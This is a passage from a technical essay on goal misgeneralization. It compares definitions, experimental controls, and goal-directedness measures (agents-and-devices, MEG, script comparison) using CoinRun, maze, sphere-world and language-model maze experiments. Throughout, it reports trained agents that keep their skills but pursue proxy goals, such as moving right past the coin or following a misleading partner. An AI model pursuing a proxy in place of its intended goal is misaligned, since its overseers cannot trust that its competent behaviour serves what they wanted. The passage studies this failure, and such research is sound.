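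The two definitions classify the following case differently. Suppose that shrinking the game image for the agent erases the cheese whenever it is away from the corner, much as shrinking erased the line in about half of the mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek sampled. In every test maze, the mouse takes the shortest route to the corner. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and the mouse is plainly heading for the corner. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is a capability failure, because quick tuning could not teach the mouse to go straight to something missing from its input. At best, the mouse could learn to search the maze blindly.

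Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. The reason an agent heads for the wrong place matters little for predicting what it will do, but it matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, since a sharper image would help this mouse and a different reward would not.

Some failures are hard to classify under either definition. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses agents that propose targets and estimate whether they can reach them. This estimate depends on the agent's understanding of its own abilities and affects which target it picks. A mouse that wants the cheese but wrongly judges it out of reach may go to the corner instead, and its mistake about its abilities will look like a wrong goal.

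### The partner that leads the wrong way

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues at DeepMind, not Shah and colleagues, trained the sphere-visiting agent that followed a misleading partner. They built it for *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which studied whether an agent could learn from a partner within a single episode.

The agent moves over bumpy terrain with obstacles and coloured spheres. Each episode has a correct cyclic order for visiting the spheres, which the agent can follow in either direction. The first sphere it visits always earns 1 point. After that, the agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere, loses 1 for each wrong one and gets nothing for going straight back to the sphere it just left. With five spheres, an order picked at random has a 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

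During training, the expert partner was absent for parts of the episode, and the agent learned to keep repeating the route after the expert disappeared. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

Shah and colleagues then tested the trained agent in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. The partner was either the usual expert, one that acted at random, or an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following its partner, and with the anti-expert it scored far below a random policy.

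Suppose the agent follows the anti-expert to ten spheres. It earns 1 point for the first and loses 1 for each of the other nine, so its total is −8. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with 0 or 1. The low score is evidence of skill, because an agent has to find its way to ten spheres to collect nine penalties.

Since the agent could observe its past rewards, it could have done better than following the anti-expert by choosing at random among the spheres it had not just come from. In a cycle of five, each sphere has two correct neighbours. If the agent has lost a point for going from sphere A to sphere B, then A is not one of B's neighbours, so two of the other three spheres are. Choosing among those three at random would earn an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, while following the anti-expert again would lose a point.

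By contrast, Shah and colleagues deliberately caused a capability failure by flipping the same agent's view upside down. In slides about their paper, Langosco and colleagues did something similar with CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's view. Runs like these are a useful check on how experimenters measure competence, because a measure that stays high when the agent can barely make out its surroundings is measuring something else.

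The partner experiment leaves little doubt that the agent stayed competent, but it is less clear that the agent could have achieved the intended goal, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires. Bhoopchand and colleagues show an episode in which the agent has no partner and can't solve the task. An agent that stopped following the anti-expert would be in much the same position. Bhoopchand and colleagues did train another agent that learned to find the order by trial and error, but only in small, flat worlds with four spheres. When they made the worlds larger as training went on, the agent remained dependent on its partner. The training method can therefore produce this skill, but this doesn't show that the agent in Shah and colleagues' test had it.

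It is also unclear whether the agent's network registered the penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a neuron that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it had received. They also used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity, to look for signs of the partner's presence, but they did not use it to look for signs of a penalty.

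The result is a clear case of goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' definition, but only a likely one by Shah and colleagues' definition, because they did not report whether brief retraining with unreliable partners would have brought out the intended behaviour.

### What each control rules out

No single control supports all three claims.

| Control | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
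|---|---|---|
| Return on ordinary levels | The agent never learned the task | Its skills may fail in the new situation |
| Proxy return on distinguishing levels | The change destroyed the agent's skills | It may be unable to reach or see the intended target |
| Agent trained on the test distribution | The test is too hard for this network and algorithm | The agent under test may still lack the skill |
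| Comparison with a random policy | The score is what aimless movement would earn | Which goal produced the difference |
| Removing unsolvable levels | No policy could have succeeded | The levels may still be too hard for this agent |
| Brief retraining | The agent lacked the skill that the intended goal requires | The retraining may have taught the skill |
| Probe for the target | The network holds no information about the target | The policy may be unable to use that information |

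Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied the controls in the first two rows to their three grid worlds. Agents earned high returns on non-distinguishing levels after every kind of training, except for keys-and-chests agents trained only on distinguishing levels. The researchers then scored every agent on distinguishing levels by the proxy goal, which they had never used as a training reward. In one mouse world, the agent got 1 point the first time it reached the corner, and in the other it got 1 point for reaching the dish. In keys and chests, the score was the average number of keys the agent carried. The agents that did badly by the intended goal did well by the proxy goal, so they had kept enough skill to pursue it.

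A proxy return needs its own ceiling. In the corner maze, the generator for test levels puts a wall on the corner itself about a quarter of the time. When the corner is open, other walls still cut it off in about 18% of levels. Even a perfect corner-seeker would therefore reach the corner in only about

0.75 × 0.82 ≈ 61% of test levels.

An experimenter who expected a score near 100% might wrongly conclude that the agent had lost some of its skills.

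Abdel Sadek and colleagues had two possible ceilings for the intended goal, the exact best return in each level and the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels. Both are worth reporting. Suppose the best possible return averages 0.90, agents trained only on distinguishing levels earn 0.85, and the agent under test earns 0.20. The 0.05 gap between the first two reflects how hard the levels are for this kind of network, and the experimenter has to explain the remaining 0.65. However, the agents that set the second ceiling were trained differently from the agent under test. Their success shows that the network could have learned to fetch cheese from anywhere in the maze, but a corner-seeking mouse may never have learned to.

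Unsolvable levels are easier to handle because the shortest-path calculation that gives the best return also identifies them. Walls cut off the cheese in too few test mazes to explain a collapse in the score, but those mazes could hide a small difference between agents.

Comparing the agent with a random policy is most informative in environments with penalties. In the sphere world, a competent agent with the wrong goal can score far below a random policy. CoinRun has no negative rewards, and an agent that runs past the coin gets 0, just like one that falls into the first chasm, so the experimenter needs a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the coin. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, but they did this on the training levels, so the results can't show whether moving the coin made the agent clumsier.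 This matters little for their main result, because every episode they counted as goal misgeneralization ended with the agent at the far end of the level. Counting deaths in the test levels too would still be better, and would take almost no extra work.

### If the agent never learned to recognize the coin

When the coin in CoinRun always lies at the end of the level, the agent can earn the full reward without learning to tell the coin apart from the background. If it never learned to do so, one could argue that the experiment reveals a gap in its perception and not a wrong goal, although the usual account is that the agent sees the coin and runs past it.

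Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example supports this argument. They say the assistant is not capable of choosing the flight with the fewest daytime legs, because it has no feature that counts them. By the same reasoning, a network with no feature for coins is not capable of fetching one, so the best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization would be a capability failure.

The evidence on whether the CoinRun agent perceives the coin is mixed. Langosco and colleagues studied the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference. The critic shares its image-processing layers with the part that chooses actions, so the coin may barely register in either. However, maps of the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate sometimes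 highlighted the coin, and the researchers concluded that it might matter somewhat.

The agents' behaviour also gives mixed evidence about whether they responded to the coin. Shah and colleagues' agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, as would an agent that couldn't see the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, which suggests that they responded to it at least a little.

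One reply to the objection is that failing to recognize the coin is part of having learned the wrong goal. An agent that only needs to move right doesn't need to detect the coin, so training does little to encourage that ability. If goal misgeneralization required an agent to recognize the target it ignores, the term would exclude many agents that had learned a simple proxy. This is a good reason to prefer Langosco and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't answer the objection under Shah and colleagues' definition, which requires that quick tuning could bring out the intended behaviour.

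In theory, an agent can misgeneralize its goal even if it perceives its environment correctly. The proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses an agent whose model of its environment is correct except for the goal. Such an agent would know where the coin was and still pursue something else. The proof shows only that such an agent is possible, and the CoinRun agent may not be one.

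Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes weaken the objection by giving the cheese its own grid in the agent's input, so the mouse can't confuse it with a wall. But in the corner maze with a leakage rate of zero, the cheese is always in the corner and the episode ends when the mouse reaches it, so this grid never changes during training and the network can safely ignore it. In the dish maze, the cheese moves from level to level, so its grid carries information, but the six dish grids carry the same information during training.

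The objection is much weaker against the keys-and-chests and Monster Gridworld experiments. Those agents had to find chests or apples in many different places to earn any reward in training, so they must have been able to recognize them. An experimenter can therefore avoid most of the problem by choosing a proxy that still requires the agent to see the intended target.

In CoinRun, a natural check would be to train a linear probe to detect from the network's activity whether a coin is visible. Hermann and Lampinen could read colours and shapes even from untrained networks, so the probe would have to do clearly better on the trained network than on an untrained one of the same design. Even then, the policy might be unable to use the information. Brief retraining is a more decisive test because it measures whether the agent can learn to fetch the coin.

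### How much retraining is too much

Shah and colleagues require only that the tuning be quick compared with learning the task from scratch, which is too lenient for CoinRun. An agent that can already run, jump and dodge enemies will learn to fetch coins much faster than a new network, even if it has never seen a coin, because it only has to learn about the coin.

A fairer comparison is with agents that have the same skills but no experience of coins:

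1. Train some agents on standard levels, with a visible coin at the end.
2. Train others on the same levels with the coin invisible, so that they earn the same reward for reaching the same place.
3. Check that both kinds of agent finish new levels equally often.
4. Retrain all of them on levels with visible coins in random places the character can reach.
5. At regular intervals, test saved copies on further levels of this kind and record how often they get the coin.

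Suppose the agents that trained with visible coins take 500,000 steps to reach a good success rate, while the coin-naive agents show no improvement until 3 million. The first group's faster improvement must then depend on something they had already learned about coins. Retraining has gone on too long once the coin-naive agents begin to improve, because from then on it could be teaching the skill. This limit differs between environments, so the experimenter has to measure it each time.

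If both kinds of agent improve at the same rate, the result is harder to interpret. The agents trained with visible coins may never have learned to recognize them, or they may recognize coins but be slow to stop running to the end. The second explanation is plausible because early preferences survived a second stage of training in the agents that Brown and Young studied. Defining capability by quick tuning would misclassify an agent whose wrong goal is slow to change as incapable of pursuing the right one. A probe would help, because a clear signal for the coin would point to the second explanation.

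The experimenter could also freeze everything except the last layer of the policy before retraining, as Deep Feature Reweighting does for the Waterbirds classifiers. However long the retraining lasts, it can then only recombine features the network already computes. An agent that learns to fetch coins under this restriction must already have had usable information about them. A failure would be less informative, because the information might be in earlier layers in a form the last layer can't use. The coin-naive agents are needed for comparison here too, since their features might also happen to distinguish coins.

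In the closest existing result, Armstrong and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent for only 100,000 further steps on the goal a person had picked, and it got clearly more coins than a standard agent. Such fast improvement suggests that the network already had some information about coins, but the evidence isn't conclusive without a comparison to a network that had never been trained with coins.

With a language model, an experimenter can change the prompt instead of retraining the model. One of the ten worked examples in Gopher's prompt, which all had two unknowns, could be replaced with a sum that has none. If Gopher then answered such sums directly, it would be hard to argue that the new example had taught it to add, especially since it already gave the right answer after the user replied to its needless question. Replacing half of the examples would be a weaker test, because the model could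 copy the new pattern.

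## Showing which goal the behaviour follows

An agent that keeps its skills but runs past the coin may be pursuing any of several other goals, such as moving right, reaching the end wall or reaching the place where the coin used to be. Each of these goals earns the full reward in training and leads the agent past the moved coin. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs to make another change that would cause agents with these goals to behave differently.

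### A wall the agent could walk through

Langosco and colleagues made CoinRun's end wall permeable. The candidate goals then predict different things:

| Candidate goal | Coin moved | End wall also permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Fetches the coin | Fetches the coin |
| Go where the coin used to be | Runs to the end | Stops just before the wall |
| Go to the wall | Runs to the end | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
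| Move right | Runs to the end | Walks through and keeps going |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is very likely above 97%, so "move right" fits the behaviour best. Koch and colleagues call "move right" an "action space proxy" because it is a simple pattern in the agent's actions rather than a feature of the screen, such as a yellow coin.

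The test is weaker evidence against the goal of merely touching the wall, since the agent touches it on the way through. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin at the wall, so it never learned what to do next. An agent that had been heading for the wall might carry on past it. One could check this by starting the character just to the right of the wall, with open ground beyond. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should turn back.

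### The actor and the critic

PPO, the actor-critic algorithm that trained this agent, uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate future reward. During training, PPO compares the return from each action with the critic's estimate of the expected return. After training, the agent uses only the actor, so the critic has no effect on behaviour.

Across Langosco and colleagues' 950 images, the coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates, but the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. The end wall influenced them at least as much as the coin did. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept walking.

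The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. A plausible reason is that the actor could do well by moving right and avoiding hazards, but the critic had to estimate how close the agent was to its reward, which the wall reliably indicated.

So an experimenter can't find out an agent's goal by looking only at its critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. The critic's high estimates at the wall were also correct in training, because the coin was always there. It was never trained on the area beyond the wall, so its lower estimates there may be little more than guesses. The 114 crossings are better evidence of what the agent will do.

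### The agents-and-devices test

Langosco and colleagues chose these candidate goals by watching the agent. Their formal definition instead uses a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018). That paper calls a system an agent if it is best described by the goal it pursues, and a device if it is best described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. A network that plays Go well can count as an agent even if it never looks ahead, because "it wants to win" is much simpler than a list of its weights. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

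The test starts with a trajectory, τ, which is the sequence of situations and actions in an episode.

1. List the candidate goals. Each is a reward function, R, with a prior probability η(R).
2. Work out the best actions for each goal in every situation. Assume that an agent with that goal takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and another action otherwise, and average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. This gives p(τ | R), the probability of the trajectory under that goal.
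3. Average over the goals, weighting each by its prior. The result is the agent mixture:

   p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

4. Do the same for a set of devices, d, which follow rules such as "turn right when facing a wall". The result is the device mixture:

   p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

5. Compare the two. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

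Langosco and colleagues' Definition 2.1 says that a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each goal after seeing the trajectory:

η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R)

The result depends heavily on the list of candidate goals. Suppose an object that can move in four directions takes ten steps to the right along a corridor, always with an empty cell ahead. Only one of four equally likely candidate goals lies that way. For that goal, taking the best action all ten times has a probability of 1/11 after averaging over ε. If the other goals fit too badly to matter, the agent mixture is 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. Orseau and colleagues' formula for devices gives 1/286 for taking the same action ten times in the same situation. The object is therefore an agent with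 a probability of about 87%. With 200 candidate goals, of which still only one fits, the same behaviour gives an agent mixture of 1/2,200 and a probability of about 12%.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on an object that they steered around a grid with four coloured balloons. The test classified the object as a device when it ran in circles. It still classified the object as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. An object that turned from one balloon to another fitted the description of a device better until the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. Langosco and colleagues did not include goal switching, which could cause problems with an agent that goes from key to key.

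### The published gridworld figures

To check their definition, Langosco and colleagues generated trajectories in a 20 × 20 gridworld with simple scripts, without training any agents. One candidate goal was to reach the true goal wherever it was, and each of the others was to reach a particular accessible square. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, where a lower number means a better explanation.

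| Trajectory | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random moves, unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

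The probability of an agent follows from the difference between the two likelihood figures:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(agent figure − device figure))

For goal misgeneralization, the difference is 14.1 − 30 = −15.9, so the trajectory is about 8 million times more probable under the agent mixture. For the capability failure, the difference is 72 − 69 = 3, which gives a probability of 0.047 instead of the published 0.0674. The published value implies a difference of about 2.6, so the table's likelihood figures must be rounded.

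The capability failure is only weakly device-like. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or about 69.3, so the device mixture explained the trajectory no better than guessing. The label "device" here means only that the candidate goals explained the trajectory no better either.

The test classifies both the robust and the misgeneralizing trajectories as agents, and only the reward distinguishes them. The researchers wrote the scripts to produce clear examples of each type, so the results show that the formula works on such examples but not that it would work on the messier behaviour of trained networks.

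The method doesn't scale well because it has to find the best actions for every candidate goal. That is easy in a grid with a few hundred squares. In CoinRun, it could mean training a separate agent for each goal. At about 30 hours per run, 1,000 goals would take 30,000 hours of computing. Langosco and colleagues consider this approach intractable, and add that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

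### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. The predictions come from a policy that favours better actions but still chooses partly at random. For a single decision, it is

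probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action)

Utility measures how well an outcome satisfies the goal, and β controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. The score uses whichever β predicts the system's behaviour best:

MEG = average of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

If an episode contains several decisions, their scores are added together.

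Suppose a mouse has cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 80%. The average log-probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

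A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative and avoidance is just as predictable. This could mislead someone running a two-target choice test. If the cheese is always down one path and the corner down the other, a mouse that picks the corner 90% of the time scores 0.37 for both goals. MacDermott and colleagues mention a variant that makes the score negative when a system does worse than random on a goal. The mouse would then score 0.37 for the corner and −0.37 for the cheese.

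If the goal is unknown, an algorithm can search for the utility function that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a small grid in which an agent must reach a goal area without stepping off a cliff. They enlarged the goal area from one square up to four and examined the best policy for each size. The score for the true goal fell as the area grew, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The search still found high scores, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted that behaviour better than the true goal did. So even a policy that does exactly what its designers want can appear to pursue a proxy.

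The score also depends on what the goal can refer to. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to take exactly those actions. An experimenter could avoid this problem with "move right" by defining the goal by the character's position instead of the buttons the system presses.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute. It is based on whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse reward functions, which give a reward in only a few situations.

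### Separating effort from ability

A low score on a task can mean that a system isn't pursuing the goal or that it isn't able to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by comparing a model's performance with the best it could do using the abilities it has shown elsewhere:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return with the model's abilities − random return)

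In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes the same errors and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm and the model's towers average 16 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

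Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it also had to build something. Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies.

The score covers only the goal stated in the prompt. A model that learned in training to finish quickly might score poorly because it is pursuing that goal instead, but the score would not show why. Someone studying goal misgeneralization could calculate the score twice, once using the return under the intended goal and once under the proxy. A corner-seeking mouse should score close to 1 for the corner and much lower for the cheese. The cheese score would still require estimating how well the mouse could fetch cheese if it tried, which is hard if it has never had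 to.

### Comparing the agent with scripts

A simpler idea, from the 2019 discussion of Barnett's keys-and-chests maze, is to write one program that collects keys as efficiently as possible and another that opens chests as efficiently as possible, then check which one the trained agent resembles more.

The comparison should focus on situations where the scripts would act differently. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and on 70 of them both scripts and the agent make the same move. On the other 30, the scripts disagree, and the agent follows the key script 24 times, the chest script 3 times and neither 3 times. Overall, it matches the key script 94% of the time and the chest script 73%, so both may seem to describe it fairly well. On the steps where the scripts disagree, it matches the key script 80% of the time and the chest script 10%.

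The scripts also need the same view of the maze as the agent. If an agent sees only the cells around it, picking up a nearby key may be sensible even if its goal is to open chests, because it doesn't know how many chests lie ahead. A chest-opening script that saw the whole maze might leave the key, so the agent would wrongly appear to value keys for their own sake.

Two scripts may be too few. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it hard to define a proxy goal for keys and chests, and Langosco and colleagues' agent collected keys but also opened chests. A third script that gathers every key before opening any chests might describe such an agent better than either of the first two.

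The same approach works with language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the moves of the open model GPT-OSS-20B with the best moves in mazes drawn as text. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached its goal in 98.9% of these runs but picked up the key in 17%. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% were towards the key. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a random suboptimal move would go towards the key.

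In another set of mazes, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A model that ignored keys and had no other reason to prefer either route would have done so about half the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Comparing the model's path only with the best route would have shown that it made mistakes, but not that it favoured routes with keys.

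### What behaviour can't settle

All of these methods require the experimenter to supply something in advance:

| Method | What the experimenter must supply |
|---|---|
| Agents and devices | A list of goals and a list of devices, with a prior for each, and the best actions for every goal |
| MEG with a known goal | A utility function and a way to run other policies in the environment |
| MEG with an unknown goal | The features the goal could depend on, a family of utility functions and a way to run other policies |
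| Everitt and colleagues' score | A goal, a random baseline and subtasks that measure the relevant abilities |
| Scripts | A program for each candidate goal |

An experiment can therefore only show which goal best explains the behaviour among those the experimenter considered. In CoinRun, "move right" explained the agent's behaviour better than three alternatives, but "get as far as possible from the starting point" would also take the agent through the wall. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that any measurement of a system's agency depends on the reference frame used to make it.

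Mistaken beliefs can also look like a wrong goal, as with the mouse that wrongly judges the cheese out of reach. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct GPT-OSS-20B's picture of the maze from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were blurry, though, and some of these matches could be coincidental, so the figure is better evidence that mistaken beliefs can explain wrong moves than of how often they do.

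*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that predictions can fail even under favourable assumptions. It considers an AI system that always chooses what it expects to work best and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. An observer can see these decisions and their results but not the system's internal model of the world.

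In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and some patients will now take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The researchers construct two internal models that fit all the training data equally well but predict different success rates for these patients:

| Internal model | Treatment A | Treatment B | Choice |
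|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 80% | B |
| Model 2 | 80% | 40% | A |

The observer can't tell which model the AI uses, so past behaviour narrows the possibilities but doesn't reveal which treatment the AI will choose. Before the observer sees any data, B's expected advantage over A in the AI's internal model could be anywhere from −1 to 1, where 1 means that B always works and A never does. The data narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the range still includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

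The range is wider if the AI is pursuing a proxy. Suppose it is trying to improve its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of the cases where the intended measure is good. The bounds are then −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the data do not narrow the original range at all.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that the bounds can become tighter when the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in several environments and the observer has data from each of them. This supports testing an agent under several changes, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin and then made the wall permeable. But if the observer knows that some part of the environment will change but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

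## Counting outcomes as intended, proxy or neither

An experimenter who tests an agent on a thousand levels should decide how to classify the outcomes before the test. Otherwise, if the agent runs past the coin and then falls into a chasm, the experimenter could attribute the failure to a wrong goal or to a lack of skill, depending on which supports their argument.

### A rule for CoinRun

The game that Cobbe and colleagues built does not end just because the character reaches the far wall, so the experimenter needs a check that records when it first gets there. Each episode then falls into one category:

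| What happens | Category |
|---|---|
| The character touches the coin before reaching the end of the level | Intended |
| It reaches the end without having touched the coin | Proxy |
| It dies before reaching either | Neither (death) |
| 1,000 steps pass before it reaches either | Neither (time-out) |
| The coin happens to lie at the end, so it reaches both together | Both |

The proxy category corresponds to what Koch and colleagues counted as failures of objective, and the neither category to what they counted as failures of capability. Episodes in the last row give no evidence about the agent's goal, so the experimenter should report them separately.

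The experimenter should decide in advance how to count two kinds of episode. In the first, the agent reaches the wall at the end and then turns back for the coin. The table counts this as proxy because the agent reached the end first, but the game would still give the full reward. If this happens often, the experimenter should report it separately, since an agent that looks for the coin at the end before searching elsewhere differs from one that ignores it. In the second, the agent passes the coin and dies before the end. This counts as "neither" because the agent never reached the proxy target, but the number of these episodes is worth reporting.

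### A rule for two objects in a maze

In the maze that Ramanauskas and Şimşek redesigned, touching either object ends the episode, so no episode can count as both intended and proxy. The agent cannot die, so the only other ending is a time-out at 500 steps, which counts as neither.

The "neither" category catches few incompetent agents, because even an agent that moves at random usually bumps into an object before time runs out. If it wanders for 90 steps and ends up at the yellow gem, the simple rule counts the gem as its choice. A stricter rule would count an object as chosen only if the agent reached it within, say, three times the length of the shortest path, and would put slower episodes under "neither".

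Time-outs need their own count because they distort the average episode length, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek used to measure competence. They point out that an agent could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4 if it was fully capable on most levels and stuck on the rest, though they rarely saw this. Such an agent would time out in about 40% of levels:

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 500 ≈ 202 steps

An agent that went straight to an object in 81% of levels and timed out in the other 19% would average about 98 steps, almost the same as a random agent's 96.

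Whether an episode can count as both intended and proxy depends on which events end it. In the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, reaching the dish ends the episode but reaching the corner does not, so a mouse can visit the corner, go on to the cheese and score well on both goals. With γ = 0.999, a detour of 20 steps reduces the reward for the cheese by only about 2%. In the corner maze, the experimenter should record whether the mouse reached the corner or the cheese first, as well as whether it reached each one.

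### How often the agent succeeds by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in many levels, because the coin often lies on the only route to the end. The invisible-target control measures how often this happens. The experimenter runs the same agent on the same levels, with the coin in the same place but invisible to the agent, and counts the coins it collects.

The agent that Shah and colleagues trained earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin. Only the coin earned reward, so seeing it made almost no difference to how often the agent got it.

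Langosco and colleagues found that the agent reached the end without the coin slightly less often when the coin was visible than when it was invisible. The two studies' results are compatible if the coin had a small effect, and the studies also used different training algorithms and networks. But the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent collected more coins, because the rate would also fall if the unfamiliar sight of a coin in mid-level made the agent jump badly and die more often. Counting all the outcomes with and without the visible coin would distinguish these explanations.

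A random policy is a poor substitute for the control. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, some trained agents still reached one of the two objects in 38 steps on average when both were invisible, compared with 96 for a random agent. Training had evidently taught them to search efficiently, so within a short time limit they would reach an object by accident more often than a random policy would.

### Correcting for accidents

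With one target, a simple model splits the episodes into two kinds. In a share p of them, the agent pursues the target and always gets it. In the rest, it ignores the target but hits it by accident with probability b. The observed success rate is then

observed = p + (1 − p) × b

and solving for p gives

p = (observed − b) / (1 − b)

Armstrong and colleagues' CoinRun results show how much this matters. Their standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, and a script that moved right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5%. If the script's rate is a fair estimate of b, the agent pursued the coin in only

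(0.591 − 0.555) / (1 − 0.555) ≈ 8% of episodes.

The same calculation gives about 36% for the agent trained with the human's choice, which got 71.7% of the coins. These figures are rough because a script that dies more often than a trained agent will hit fewer coins by accident, which would make b too low and p too high. The invisible-target control avoids this problem by using the agent itself.

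With two targets that each end the episode, an accident can also take a success away. Suppose the agent heads for the red line in a share p of episodes and for the yellow gem in the rest, and touches the other object first with probability b. The line then gets

observed = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × b

so

p = (observed − b) / (1 − 2b)

With Ramanauskas and Şimşek's accident rate of about 20%, the formula converts a score of 80% to 100%, which matches their standard for a full preference. If an agent reaches the line first in 35% of episodes, it headed for the line in 25% of them, because (0.35 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25. The one-target formula would wrongly give 19%.

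The two-target correction depends on several assumptions, and each can fail:

- **Accidents are equally likely in both directions.** If an agent heading for the gem touches the line first 10% of the time, and one heading for the line touches the gem first 30% of the time, the denominator is still 0.6 but the numerator becomes 0.35 − 0.10. The answer rises from 25% to 42%.
- **The accident rate is the same for every agent.** Ramanauskas and Şimşek estimated it from one agent. With a b of 15%, the answer would be 29%, and with 25% it would be 20%.
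- **The agent always heads for one of the objects.** An agent that goes to whichever is nearer may score 50%, and the formula will report that it headed for the line half the time, although it has no preference.
- **The agent does not avoid the other object.** A score of 90% gives a p of 117%, which is impossible. At least one assumption must therefore have failed for the red-line agents that scored above 80%.

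The experimenter also has to exclude time-outs before the calculation. If time-outs are equally likely whichever object the agent pursues, the experimenter can apply the formula to the remaining episodes.

The correction also increases sampling error. Dividing by 0.6 turns an uncertainty of 3 percentage points in the observed rate into 5 points in p. As b approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero, and the objects are in each other's way so often that the outcome gives almost no information.

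### Which episodes to count

Langosco and colleagues measured capability failure on training levels and goal misgeneralization on test levels, so subtracting both rates from 100% does not give the share of test levels in which the agent got the coin. For example, if the agent failed in 5% of training episodes and ran to the end without the coin in 40% of test episodes, the subtraction gives 55%. But the agent could have died in another 15% of test episodes and got the coin in only 45%.

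Even within one test, there are several reasonable denominators. Imagine 1,000 levels, of which 100 have the coin at the end. In the other 900, the agent gets the coin 360 times, reaches the end without it 450 times, and dies or runs out of time 90 times. The proxy rate is

- 45% of all levels,
- 50% of the levels that separate the goals, and
- 56% of the separating levels in which the agent reached either target.

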